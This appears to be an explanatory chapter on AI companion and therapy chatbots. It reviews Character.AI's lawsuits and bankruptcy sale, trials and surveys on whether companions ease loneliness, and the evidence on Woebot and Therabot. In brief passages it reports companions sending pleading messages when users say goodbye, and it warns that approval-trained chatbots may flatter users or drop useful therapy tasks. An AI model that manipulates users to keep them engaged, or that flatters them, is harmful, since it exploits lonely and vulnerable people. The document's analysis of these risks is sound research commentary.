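De Freitas and colleagues say that many companion apps, including Character.AI, have sessions as long as those on gaming platforms but lose many users over the long run. Character.AI's history is a partial test of whether that kind of engagement makes a good business.

By March 2023, Character.AI had raised more than $200 million at an estimated valuation of $1 billion, according to Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023). In 2024, Google paid $2.7 billion to license its technology, according to AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process* (2026).

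That same year Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after a breakdown closely tied to a romantic and sexual relationship with one of the service's characters. His mother sued. Asked about the case in 2025, the company declined to discuss pending litigation but pointed to new safety features, including a separate version for teenagers, parental controls and time-spent notices, according to Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that in 2026 the company settled multiple lawsuits that accused it of pushing teenagers toward self-harm and suicide. The settlements don't establish what caused Setzer's death, but his hours with the character would have counted as a success under any measure of session length.

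Character.AI also gave up some engagement. It capped use by under-18s at two hours a day and barred them from open-ended chats, according to Psychiatric Times (2026), which describes young users mourning "the only 'person' who listens." As with GPT-4o, their distress doesn't show whether the service was good for them.

On October 12, 2026, the company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a US business keep operating while it reorganizes or sells itself. Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) invited bids for all or nearly all of its assets. According to AiSeek, the company's court filings listed assets and debts of between $50 million and $100 million each.

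The auction ended in early December. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a new company backed by the investment firm Octave Advisors, won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid of more than $32 million. Disney agreed to pay $20 million, mainly for a license to some of the intellectual property, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the cash part of the winning bid was $24.7 million. State regulators were still objecting ahead of a court hearing later in December.

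Attorneys general from 42 states had tried to block a sale because of the chat records. They say the records cover more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million that belong to minors. The winning bid comes to only about $1.50 per American account, even if the brand and the models were worth nothing.

That price is good evidence that a large, engaged audience doesn't guarantee a valuable company, but it doesn't show that engagement caused the failure. The legal claims, the limits on minors and the cost of generating replies could all have contributed, and a buyer in a bankruptcy auction pays less than an investor in a boom. The 2023 valuation also came before Google licensed the technology. Chai's revenue, by contrast, has grown.

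Average session length would not have distinguished between the two businesses, because it doesn't measure the revenue or cost of an hour of conversation. An hour from an adult subscriber brings in money, while an hour from a 14-year-old who pays nothing costs money to serve and may lead to a lawsuit. Character.AI's new owner could calculate revenue, computing costs and retention separately for paying adults, other adults and teenagers, and see how each changed when the limits on minors took effect.

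## Do companions reduce loneliness? Trials and surveys

Character.AI's bankruptcy set a price for its audience, but neither that price nor the hours of use behind it show whether the app made anyone less lonely. Researchers, mostly at universities, have tried to find out by asking people. Some studies find that companions relieve loneliness, while others find that the people who rely on them most are doing worst. Both findings can be true because the researchers question people at different times and compare users with different groups.

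### How researchers score loneliness

Psychologists define loneliness as a gap between the contact people have and the contact they want. A person can be content alone at home or lonely at a crowded party, so counting friends or messages can't measure loneliness.

The usual measure is the UCLA Loneliness Scale. Its 1996 version has 20 questions, such as "How often do you feel left out?" and "How often do you feel that you lack companionship?" Each answer is scored from 1 for "never" to 4 for "always." For questions where "always" indicates less loneliness, such as "How often do you feel close to people?", researchers reverse the scores before calculating the total, which ranges from 20 to 80.

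A short version has three questions, about how often a person lacks companionship, feels left out and feels isolated. The answers are "hardly ever" (1), "some of the time" (2) and "often" (3). Someone who often lacks companionship, feels left out some of the time and often feels isolated scores 8 out of 9.

Questions that ask "how often" cover a stretch of someone's life, so the answers shouldn't change much during a 70-minute chat. To detect quicker changes, researchers reword the questions as statements about the present, such as "I feel left out," and ask how much people agree. A lower score just after a chat shows relief. To learn whether Denise's life has become less lonely, someone has to ask her again weeks later, and not right after she closes the app.

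### Relief after fifteen minutes

The best-known studies supporting companions measure relief from loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) report six studies. They began the work after Replika's chief executive and investors told them that the app makes people less lonely. In one experiment, they randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes on one of several activities, including chatting with a chatbot, and scored their loneliness out of 100 before and after. The chatbot was an early version of Jessie, the companion that some of the same researchers later used to study goodbyes.

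| Activity | Before | After | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chatting with a chatbot they believed was a person | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Chatting with another person | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Chatting with a chatbot | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as a conversation with a stranger did. Its benefit was 11.7 points compared with doing nothing, but the people who did nothing had to spend the time without any device, person or pet, which is lonelier than most people's evenings. The benefit was 3.7 points compared with YouTube, which people already use for company.

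That smaller figure is also uncertain. The analysis included only 54 people who used the chatbot and 37 who watched YouTube, and the published statistics imply a margin of error of about 4.7 points either way. The difference between the two groups' falls in loneliness is not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that companions relieve loneliness more than YouTube does. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that they do because the fall was significant in the chatbot group but not in the YouTube group.

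In a further experiment, De Freitas and colleagues compared a companion with two other chatbots, one that showed no empathy and one that could do only basic tasks. Feeling heard explained more of the relief from loneliness than the chatbot's conversational skill did. That fits someone like Denise, who may need a reply that takes her problem seriously more than she needs advice about her sister.

### What a week of chats adds

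The same team then ran a seven-day version. People in one group talked with a companion for 15 minutes a day and rated their loneliness before and after each chat. People in a control group only rated their loneliness once a day. The analysis covered the 314 companion users and 362 controls who completed all seven days.

Loneliness fell after each day's chat. Over the week, the average score was 36.6 before a chat and 30.7 after it. Scores after the chat were also lower than the control group's, and the difference was significant on four of the seven days.

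But the control group became less lonely too, by about 1.4 points a day, or more than 8 points between the first day and the last. That is a larger drop than the 5.9 points from an average chat, even though the control group only answered a few questions. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the daily check-ins may have felt caring. People may also answer differently once they have seen the same questions several times. A company that tested its app for a week without a control group could have attributed this improvement to the app.

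The relief doesn't seem to have lasted until the next chat. The control group's average loneliness score was 37.1 on day 2, 35.0 on day 3 and 33.1 on day 5. Companion users averaged 36.6 just before their daily chats, so they appear to have started each session about as lonely as the control group. The comparison is rough because it sets an average for the whole week against three single days, and because more companion users than controls dropped out. Still, it suggests that "reduces loneliness over a week" means temporary relief on seven separate evenings rather than a lasting change.

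An evening of relief is worth having, even if it doesn't cure loneliness. But for Denise, a companion that makes 9:40 to 10:50 bearable every night and leaves her just as lonely the next day is a different product from one that gradually makes her less lonely.

### A chatbot, a stranger or a journal

Researchers at the University of British Columbia tested for lasting change. They recruited 296 first-semester students, since many students at that stage have left old friends and not yet made new ones, and randomly assigned them to one of three daily activities for two weeks. *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) describes the trial as preregistered, meaning the researchers committed to a plan before they saw the results.

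One group chatted on the messaging app Discord with "Sam," a chatbot built on GPT-4o mini. The researchers instructed Sam to listen actively, validate the student's feelings and show care without judging. Students in the second group texted a randomly chosen fellow first-year student and were told to send at least one meaningful message a day. The third group wrote a single sentence about their day in a journal. All three groups completed the UCLA scale before the trial and on day 15.

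Loneliness fell by around 9% among the students who texted a peer, and by around 2% both among those who chatted with Sam and among those who kept the journal, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

We can use the journal group to work out what Sam added. Suppose the average student began with a score of 40 on the 20-to-80 scale.

| Activity | Fall in loneliness | Fall in points | Gain over the journal |
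|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Texting a peer | 9% | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Chatting with Sam | 2% | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Writing a journal | 2% | 0.8 | n/a |

A before-and-after study of Sam alone would have shown a 2% reduction in loneliness, which a company could have truthfully advertised. That reduction disappears after subtracting the journal group's change, much as ASCOT subtracts the quality of life a client would have had without care. The same subtraction shrinks the peer's benefit from 3.6 points to 2.8. Some of the apparent effect of a new acquaintance probably came from participants settling in over the two weeks.

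The margin of error for comparing any two groups would be about 2 points either way, assuming equal groups of about 99 students, a standard deviation of 10 points, and a correlation of 0.7 between students' first and second scores. On those assumptions, chance would not easily explain the peer's gain of 2.8 points, while Sam's true effect could be a benefit or a harm of up to 2 points. The trial is therefore good evidence that Sam was worse than a peer, but it can't rule out that Sam helped a little.

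### What the other measures would have shown

The trial also collected several of the measures that companies rely on, and most of them would not have shown the difference. Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that students in both texting groups exchanged an average of eight to ten messages a day, so an engagement count would have been about the same for both groups.

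The researchers analyzed the conversations and found that Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did. An empathy score would therefore have wrongly ranked Sam above the first-year students, and software that grades call center transcripts probably would have done the same.

Mood ratings alone would have made Sam look effective too. Students felt less negative after chatting with it than after writing in the journal, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. This agrees with the 15-minute experiments, but the better moods did not lead to less loneliness over the two weeks.

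The measure that came closest to matching the loneliness results was whether students continued voluntarily after the trial ended. Those with a human partner were the most likely to continue, followed by those with Sam and then those with a journal. Human partners also reduced loneliness the most, but Sam and the journal did equally little to reduce it.

Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, thinks Sam's users lacked the chance to give something back. They expressed far less empathy toward the chatbot than students expressed toward each other. The trial didn't test this explanation, and a company could misapply it by building a chatbot that seems to need comforting, which wouldn't give users a friend. Some companions already send pleading messages when users say goodbye.

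There are simpler explanations. A fellow student can suggest meeting in person, and a third of the students in the peer group exchanged contact details at the end. The human partners had also met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting, which may have given them a head start. Petrova notes that most of the students were not severely lonely to begin with, so they had limited room to improve.

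The result may not apply to people with fewer chances to make friends. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, points out that students are surrounded by potential friends and that a companion might be more valuable to isolated older adults. Denise is between these two groups. She is new in town, like the students, but no university has paired her with another newcomer. A product that made such a match might help her more than a better chatbot.

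### The OpenAI and MIT trial

The UBC researchers compared a chatbot with other activities. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial, in which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab compared different ways of using ChatGPT. Over four weeks, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot, or about 11 per person per day, close to the number in the UBC trial.

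The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine conditions, each combining a way of communicating (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with a kind of conversation (personal, non-personal or on any topic the participant liked). They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

An early version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* reported that some kinds of use "initially appeared beneficial in mitigating loneliness." The revised abstract reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes, even though the conversations differed. With about 327 people for each way of communicating, the trial could have missed a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, but it would probably have detected a large one. The result doesn't support the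 worry that an expressive voice makes a chatbot much more isolating, or companies' hope that it makes one much more comforting.

The trial's other finding, which received more attention, was that people who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, regardless of condition. The researchers randomized the voice and the topic, but participants decided how much to talk, so the trial doesn't show that heavy use made them lonely.

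Suppose, for example, that a chatbot lowers everyone's loneliness score by 2 points. People who start at 55 have empty evenings and use it for an hour a day, while people who start at 40 use it for ten minutes. After a month, the heavy users score 53 and the light users 38. The heavy users are still 15 points lonelier, although the chatbot helped both groups equally.

Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start can reduce this problem but can't remove it. If Denise's sister stops calling in the second week, Denise will probably become lonelier and talk to her companion more, and adjusting for her first-day score won't correct for that. Random assignment avoids the problem because the group each person is placed in doesn't depend on events in their life.

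Cathy Mengying Fang, the paper's lead author, warned against concluding that more use necessarily harms people. Her reasons, reported in MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*, were that the study did not control how long people used the chatbot and had no comparison group that went without it. Without such a group, the randomized part of the study can only compare versions of the chatbot with each other, as an A/B test does.

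*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* reports a 2025 experiment that randomly assigned people to versions of a chatbot adjusted to seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly, then followed them over 20 daily sessions. The researchers did not vary how many hours people spent with the chatbot. Zhao and colleagues cite the experiment among the studies that found limited evidence of changes in well-being over a few weeks.

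### Taking the assistant away

Most people who would join a chatbot study have already used one, so researchers find it increasingly hard to observe a group's first month of use. Zhao and colleagues instead took AI assistants away from 625 regular ChatGPT users, paying them to stop and blocking dozens of assistants with a browser extension.

Compared with a one-day break from AI, a two-week break lowered loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, or one point on a scale with a standard deviation of 10 points. People who took the longer break also reported more in-person contact and more social support. Two weeks after everyone could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

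An effect of this size would have been too small to detect in the UBC trial, which had less than half as many people. The effect is also surprising because only 3.2% of the conversation topics the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said they had asked family members for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking ChatGPT. An assistant not designed for companionship may still replace a few small conversations a week.

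The result calls for caution because participants knew which group they were in, and people who have given something up may expect to feel better. Those who complied for two weeks also received a bonus of $80, compared with $5.71 for one day. The money could have cheered them up, but then their general emotional state should have improved too, and it didn't change significantly. About 26% of the one-day group and 14% of the two-week group had dropped out by the end, which could bias the comparison in either direction.

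Zhao and colleagues also checked who benefited most from stopping. The benefit didn't depend on how much time people had been spending with AI each day; the estimated difference was almost exactly zero. The heaviest users should have gained the most if hours of use measured how much an assistant was harming someone's social life. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did benefit more, but account age wasn't randomly assigned, so this doesn't prove that the effect builds up over years of use.

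### Surveys of Character.AI users

Trials last weeks and recruit people willing to follow the researchers' instructions, while surveys can reach people who chose a companion for their own reasons and have used it for years. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also shared their chats. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2026.

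Its six outcome questions cover loneliness along with life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, belonging and support from others, using statements such as "I feel a sense of belonging in my community." A low score could therefore come from an unsatisfying job as well as from a lack of company.

In the study, people who used Character.AI more intensively reported higher well-being. But users who named companionship as their main reason for using it scored 0.48 standard deviations lower on well-being than other users (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.70). Among these companionship users, well-being was lower for those who used the chatbot more intensively and for those who told it more about themselves.

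The two results are compatible if people use companions heavily for different reasons. Someone who writes an adventure story with a character every night may do it because life is going well and they have time for a hobby, while someone who talks to a character every night because they have no one else to talk to is probably struggling. Averaging the two groups would hide both patterns.

The researchers measured intensity by adapting a Facebook scale that assesses how far a service has become part of someone's daily life, not how many hours they spend on it. Denise could score highly with 20 minutes a night that she would hate to miss.

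Companionship users are also hard to identify. Only 11.8% of participants, or about 133 people, chose companionship as their main purpose, but 51% used terms such as "friend" or "partner" when asked to describe their relationship with the chatbot in a few words. Among participants who shared their chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship. A company that sorted its users by stated purpose would therefore miss many companionship users, though using conversations instead would include nearly everyone.

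People with smaller social networks were slightly more likely to name companionship as their main purpose. This is consistent with loneliness leading people to companions, but a survey taken at one point in time can't rule out that companions make people lonelier. Stanford, where several of the researchers work, accordingly describes the result as a correlation (Stanford, 2026).

### A year later

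*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, surveyed Character.AI users and followed up about 12 months later. The first survey had 1,182 respondents and the second had 439, of whom 108 had stopped using the chatbots.

People who were heavily involved with Character.AI at the start tended to remain so, and people who were heavily involved a year later had lower well-being. These associations were indirect. After accounting for earlier well-being and current use, the analysis found that intensity of use, companionship use and how much people told the chatbot at the start did not directly predict their well-being a year later.

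A related analysis suggests a route through other people. Higher intensity at the second survey went with less time spent with people in person, at −0.17 standard deviations for each standard deviation of intensity. More time with people went with higher well-being, at about 0.14. The indirect effect is the product of the two:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02.

This effect is statistically distinguishable from zero but tiny in practice. Answers to the life satisfaction question averaged 4.41 with a standard deviation of 1.76, so a change of 0.02 standard deviations would be about 0.04 points. Zhang and colleagues' title, which says that companionship "predicts lower well-being through lower human interaction," could easily lead readers to imagine a much larger effect.

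The order of events is uncertain too. The researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, when they also asked about current chatbot use and well-being. Denise would give the same answers whether she sees fewer people because she talks to her companion or talks to her companion because she has moved to a town where she knows nobody.

Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the website where the researchers recruited them. Participants who had used Character.AI most intensively and those with higher well-being were less likely to return. The researchers corrected for the differences they could measure. If people who were thriving with their companions had dropped out, the correction could account for them only as well as the first survey had measured them.

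### Loneliness and use predict each other

Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, who also worked on the UBC trial, used more frequent surveys to examine whether chatbot use or emotional isolation comes first. Their study in *Psychological Science* surveyed more than 2,000 people every three months for a year. When people's chatbot use rose, their isolation tended to be slightly higher at a later survey, and a rise in isolation tended to be followed by a similar increase in chatbot use.

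This is the clearest evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use and may also result from it. Any survey that compares heavy and light users at a single point in time can't separate the two effects, so it will exaggerate the harm. But lonely people seeking company can't explain all of the apparent harm, because chatbot use also predicted later isolation.

Folk told 404 Media that the pattern was "suggestive of a negative feedback loop" but cautioned against calling it a spiral, because other changes in people's lives could drive both loneliness and companion use. A divorce could make someone lonelier in March and lead them to a companion in June. The small effects also count against a spiral. If a one-point rise in isolation raises later use by 0.1 points, and a one-point rise in use raises later isolation by 0.1 points, the first cycle adds only 0.01 points of isolation. The loop therefore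 fades quickly on average, though it might be stronger for some people.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, used Reddit posts instead of questionnaires. They identified 3,451 users who had written about "my Replika" or "my Rep" and collected their posts from the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. They compared these users with people who discussed ChatGPT and similar chatbots, people who discussed voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who had posted about neither.

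Such a study is called a quasi-experiment because the researchers try to imitate random assignment with people who made their own choices. They first matched Replika users with people who had looked similar beforehand, then calculated

effect = change among Replika users − change among matched users.

Suppose 2.0% of the Replika users' posts expressed loneliness before and 2.6% after, while the share among matched users rose from 2.0% to 2.2%. The estimated effect would be 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 percentage points. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as the time of year.

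Replika users' posts contained more language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than expected from the comparison. But the posts also expressed more grief and focused more on relationships with other people, which Yuan and colleagues consider potentially healthy.

The method works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without Replika. That is doubtful, because people often look for a companion when something has just gone wrong, and a breakup in the month before the first post would affect only one group. The starting date is a person's first post in a Replika forum, which could come long after they began using the app. Joining the forum also gives people a place to talk about loneliness, so they may write about it more without feeling lonelier. The grief is also hard to interpret, since some of it may be for a companion changed by an update.

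In 18 interviews that accompanied the analysis, some people said a companion gave them a safe place to express themselves and more confidence with other people, while others described relying on it too much or withdrawing. An average effect on language doesn't show these differences between people.

News reports tend to merge the evidence from trials and surveys. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) states in its headline that chatbots won't cure loneliness, and in a photo caption that research indicates they increase it. The UBC trial supports the headline, at least for students over two weeks. The caption relies mostly on surveys in which lonelier people may have been more likely to start using chatbots, and UBC's account stresses that its trial did not find that chatbots make people lonelier.

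### Hours of use as a warning sign

Companies already record how long each person talks, so it would be convenient if long hours indicated that someone needed help. They could do so even if loneliness leads to heavy use rather than the reverse. If Denise talks to her companion for four hours a night because she is lonely, those hours are a useful sign that she needs help, even if the companion does her no harm.

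Hours of use are somewhat related to loneliness and well-being, but they are a poor way to identify users who are lonely or doing badly. De Freitas and colleagues found that conversations with the chatbot Cleverbot in which users mentioned loneliness lasted 34 minutes on average, compared with 18 minutes for the rest. Heavier users in the OpenAI and MIT trial also did worse. On Character.AI, however, more intensive users reported higher well-being overall, so a rule based on one product could identify the wrong users on another.

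Even a consistent link between hours of use and loneliness, if weak, would lead to many errors when used to identify lonely users. Suppose the two have a correlation of 0.2, both are normally distributed, and a company flags the 10% of users who talk the most. About 17% of the flagged users would be among the loneliest tenth, compared with 10% if the company chose users at random. The other five out of six would be false alarms, and the company would miss the same share of the loneliest users.

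A change in someone's own habits might be more informative than their total hours. If Denise usually talks for half an hour a night and suddenly talks for three, something has probably happened, whereas a steady three hours may be a writing hobby. It also matters what she uses the companion for and how much she still sees other people. Chat logs don't reliably show how much she sees other people, but an app could ask her about it once a month, along with the three short UCLA questions, and ask sooner if her hours jump.

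Using hours as a target is riskier than using them as a sign, and for a target the direction of cause and effect does matter. Zhang and Zhao are considering usage limits as one way to protect vulnerable users, according to Stanford. A limit makes sense if long hours crowd out other people. If Denise is online because nobody calls, a 30-minute limit takes away her evening relief and doesn't make her sister call. Companies also can't simply borrow the case for limits from addiction treatment, since the review Dolan reported on found no proof of a distinct addiction.

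A trial could settle much of this. A companion app could randomly offer a nightly limit to some willing adults and not to others. After three months, it could ask everyone, including those who had left for an app without a limit, how lonely they felt and how much time they spent with other people.

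## Therapy chatbots: measuring the bond and the symptoms

Psychotherapy is also emotional labor, and researchers have been measuring it for much longer than AI companions. They use one questionnaire to score the relationship between client and therapist and another to score the client's symptoms. Developers of therapy chatbots, which offer treatment for mental health problems rather than company, have adopted both questionnaires.

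### Goals, tasks and bond

The therapeutic alliance is the working relationship between client and therapist. In the 1970s the psychologist Edward Bordin divided it into agreement on the goals of therapy, agreement on its tasks, and a personal bond. Suppose Denise sees a therapist about her low mood since her divorce. They agree on a goal if both want her to build a life in her new town, and on a task if both think calling one acquaintance a week is a sensible way to get there. The bond is her trust that the therapist cares about her.

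The best-known measure of the alliance is the Working Alliance Inventory. Its short version has 12 statements, four each on goals, tasks and bond, which the client rates from 1 to 5. One of the goal statements is "We agree on what is important for me to work on," and one of the bond statements is "My therapist and I respect each other." Eight of the 12 statements concern the work rather than the affection, so the inventory measures more than a thumbs-up rating does.

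Clients who report a better alliance tend to do better. Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2018), in *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy*, combined 295 studies of more than 30,000 patients and found a correlation of 0.278 between alliance and outcome in face-to-face therapy. The correlation for therapy over the internet was almost the same, at 0.275. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes with the other:

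0.278² ≈ 0.077, or about 7.7%.

*The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms* (2022) cites the same meta-analysis for a figure of 5%. Either way, alliance scores leave more than 90% of the variation in patients' results unexplained. If alliance scores and results are both normally distributed, about 59% of patients with an above-average alliance get an above-average result, compared with 41% of the rest. That difference is large enough for a therapist to take a poor score seriously, but many patients with good scores still get below-average results.

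A company that trained a chatbot to raise alliance scores would probably improve symptoms even less than the correlation between the two suggests. Part of that correlation exists because a client who feels better after two sessions is likely to think well of the therapist. A chatbot can also raise the bond score easily, for instance by telling a user every evening how much it appreciates them.

Flückiger and colleagues include a session that shows what such training could lose. A client wants the therapist to just tell him what to do, and calls the diary he has to keep "damned silly stuff." The therapist sympathizes but keeps the diary on the agenda and insists that they work out a plan together. A chatbot trained on the client's approval might well have dropped the diary. Flückiger and colleagues add that nobody can label a single response "the alliance," because the alliance develops over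 the whole course of therapy. A reward model that scores one reply at a time would therefore measure something simpler, such as warmth.

### Woebot's five-day bond

Woebot was the best-known therapy chatbot before generative AI. It used scripted conversations of five to ten minutes a day to deliver cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and question the thoughts that keep them low. *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017) compared two weeks of Woebot with a self-help e-book. Depression fell further in the Woebot group. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*, a review, gives the difference as 0.44 standard deviations, which would make the average Woebot user less depressed than about two-thirds of the e-book's readers.

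The company then measured the relationship between users and Woebot. *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent* (Darcy, Daniels and colleagues, 2021) used data from adults who signed up between November 2019 and August 2020. Three to five days after they registered, Woebot asked them to complete the short alliance inventory, with "Woebot" in place of "therapist." The table gives the average score for each part of the inventory and the highest- and lowest-scoring statements within it.

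| Part | Average | Highest-rated statement | Lowest-rated statement |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Bond | 3.84 | Woebot and the user respect each other (4.20) | Woebot cares even when it disapproves (3.54) |
| Goals | 3.25 | They are working toward agreed goals (3.54) | They set goals together (2.88) |
| Tasks | 2.99 | The activities will help bring about change (3.28) | The user sees more clearly how to change (2.53) |

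In earlier studies, clients gave human therapists an average bond score of 4.0 in individual CBT and 3.8 in group CBT. Darcy and colleagues concluded that Woebot's bond was comparable. However, those clients had been in therapy for two to eight weeks, while Woebot's users had spent less than an hour with it if they followed the usual schedule. Woebot's users were most sure that it respected them and least sure that they had learned how to change. It may have been too early to expect them to have learned this, but it was also early to conclude that they had formed a bond.

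The larger problem is that only 36,070 of 177,212 eligible people, about 20%, completed both the inventory and a two-question depression screen within five days. Anyone who disliked Woebot and deleted it on the second day was missing. The study counted an average of 3.45 or more as a high bond. If the people who didn't respond had averaged less than 3.35, the overall average would have fallen below that threshold. Therapists lose clients too, so the human scores probably have some of the same bias, but the study can't show whether it is as large.

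The study also could not show whether the bond helped, because it did not follow people to see who improved. It compared bond scores with depression at the start and found almost no relationship (a correlation of −0.04). Darcy and colleagues, who worked for Woebot's maker, acknowledged most of these limits and called for randomized trials.

*Does the Digital Therapeutic Alliance Exist?*, a 2025 review, suggests that a conversational product has a built-in advantage on this measure. The review cites a study in which a chatbot's alliance score was 0.83 standard deviations higher than a self-help book's, perhaps because few readers would say that a book likes them. That difference is nearly twice the difference in symptoms between Woebot and the e-book, although the two studies tested different chatbots.

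Woebot Health shut the app down on June 30, 2025, after about 1.5 million people had used it. Alison Darcy, the founder, told STAT that the main reason was the cost and difficulty of meeting the Food and Drug Administration's requirements for authorization. The company could not meet those requirements with a large audience or a high bond score.

### The Therabot trial

Therabot is a generative chatbot from Dartmouth College. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the project, told a federal committee in 2025 that his team first trained models on peer-support forums and therapy transcripts, but the results were unsafe or ineffective. The team then had experts write example conversations based on cognitive behavioral therapy.

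Michael Heinz, Jacobson and colleagues published a randomized trial of Therabot in *NEJM AI* in March 2025. According to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, they used Meta ads to recruit 210 adults with major depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Within each of these three groups, they randomly assigned people to a waitlist or to four weeks of Therabot with daily prompts to use it. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) gives the trial's size as 106 people, which is the number who received Therabot.

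For depression the team used the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9), on which people rate how often in the past two weeks they have had each of nine problems, such as low mood, poor sleep or thoughts of self-harm. Each answer scores 0 to 3, so the total runs from 0 to 27, and 10 is a common cutoff for likely depression. The anxiety and eating disorder groups had their own questionnaires. The table shows the average change in points, and the last column is Therabot's improvement minus the waitlist's.

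| Group | Week | Therabot | Waitlist | Gain over waitlist |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Depression | 4 | −6.13 | −2.63 | 3.50 |
| Depression | 8 | −7.93 | −4.22 | 3.71 |
| Anxiety | 4 | −2.32 | −0.13 | 2.19 |
| Anxiety | 8 | −3.18 | −1.11 | 2.07 |
| Eating disorder risk | 4 | −9.83 | −1.66 | 8.17 |
| Eating disorder risk | 8 | −10.23 | −3.70 | 6.53 |

These effects are large, roughly 0.6 to 0.9 standard deviations, but smaller than the most widely circulated figures. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) cites average reductions of 51% in depression, 31% in anxiety and 19% in concerns related to eating disorders. The 51% figure matches the eight-week fall of 7.93 points if people started at about 15.5. But people on the waitlist improved by 4.22 points without Therabot, which leaves 3.71 points, or about 24% of the starting score, attributable to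 Therabot.

Participants used Therabot for more than six hours on average, which Denise would reach in about five evenings at her usual 70 minutes. They also rated their alliance with it about as highly as clients in other studies had rated human therapists. Only people with access to Therabot could rate it, so random assignment doesn't make that comparison more reliable. The main evidence that Therabot helped is the symptom scores, while the hours and alliance ratings mostly show that people were willing to use it.

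Jacobson told the committee that a clinical team monitored every message in the Therabot trial in near real time and stepped in when necessary. According to Dartmouth, the researchers warned that generative chatbots can become dangerous to people in crisis without such oversight.

### What a waitlist comparison can't show

A waitlist controls for improvement that would have happened anyway, but everyone on it knows they are getting nothing. Some may be disappointed, or may delay looking for other help because their turn is coming, and either would make the chatbot look better. People with the chatbot, meanwhile, expect it to work and get daily attention from it.

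Comparing a treatment with a waitlist also doesn't show why the treatment worked. According to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, the Therabot team suggested three reasons for its success: methods drawn from established therapies, access at any hour, and free-flowing personal conversation. A general assistant such as ChatGPT offers the last two. If those two produced most of the benefit, the expert-written training conversations mattered less than the team believed. Heinz and colleagues, quoted in Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), point out that developers haven't trained or evaluated companion chatbots for treating clinical symptoms. The trial doesn't show how a companion chatbot would have done in Therabot's place.

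Separating the effect of a chatbot's therapy from the effect of its company requires an active control, meaning a comparison group that gets something to do. FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) describes the strictest version, a sham product that matches the real one in everything, including how often and how long people use it, except the specific therapeutic element. Deciding what to leave out is harder for a therapy chatbot than for a blood pressure drug, because a warm bond may be part of the treatment. If the sham chatbot is just as warm, the trial won't count any benefit from the warmth. If it is cold, people will notice and stop using it. One solution is to have three groups: a therapy chatbot, an equally friendly chatbot with no therapy in it, and a waitlist. Comparing the friendly chatbot with the waitlist would show what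 company adds, and comparing the two chatbots would show what the therapy adds.

Trials with active controls, which Therabot's trial lacked, have had less favorable results. In a 2025 trial in *BMC Psychology*, Liana Spytska randomly assigned 104 women with anxiety disorders in active war zones to daily support from a chatbot called Friend or to hour-long sessions with a therapist three times a week. Anxiety on one standard scale fell by 30% with the chatbot and by 45% with the therapist. This was a demanding comparison, because most patients never get three sessions a week. Unlike Therabot's trial, it had no untreated group, so it is unclear how much of the 30% drop would have happened anyway. In the University of British Columbia's loneliness trial, a supportive chatbot did no better than a one-sentence journal, though that chatbot offered company rather than treatment.

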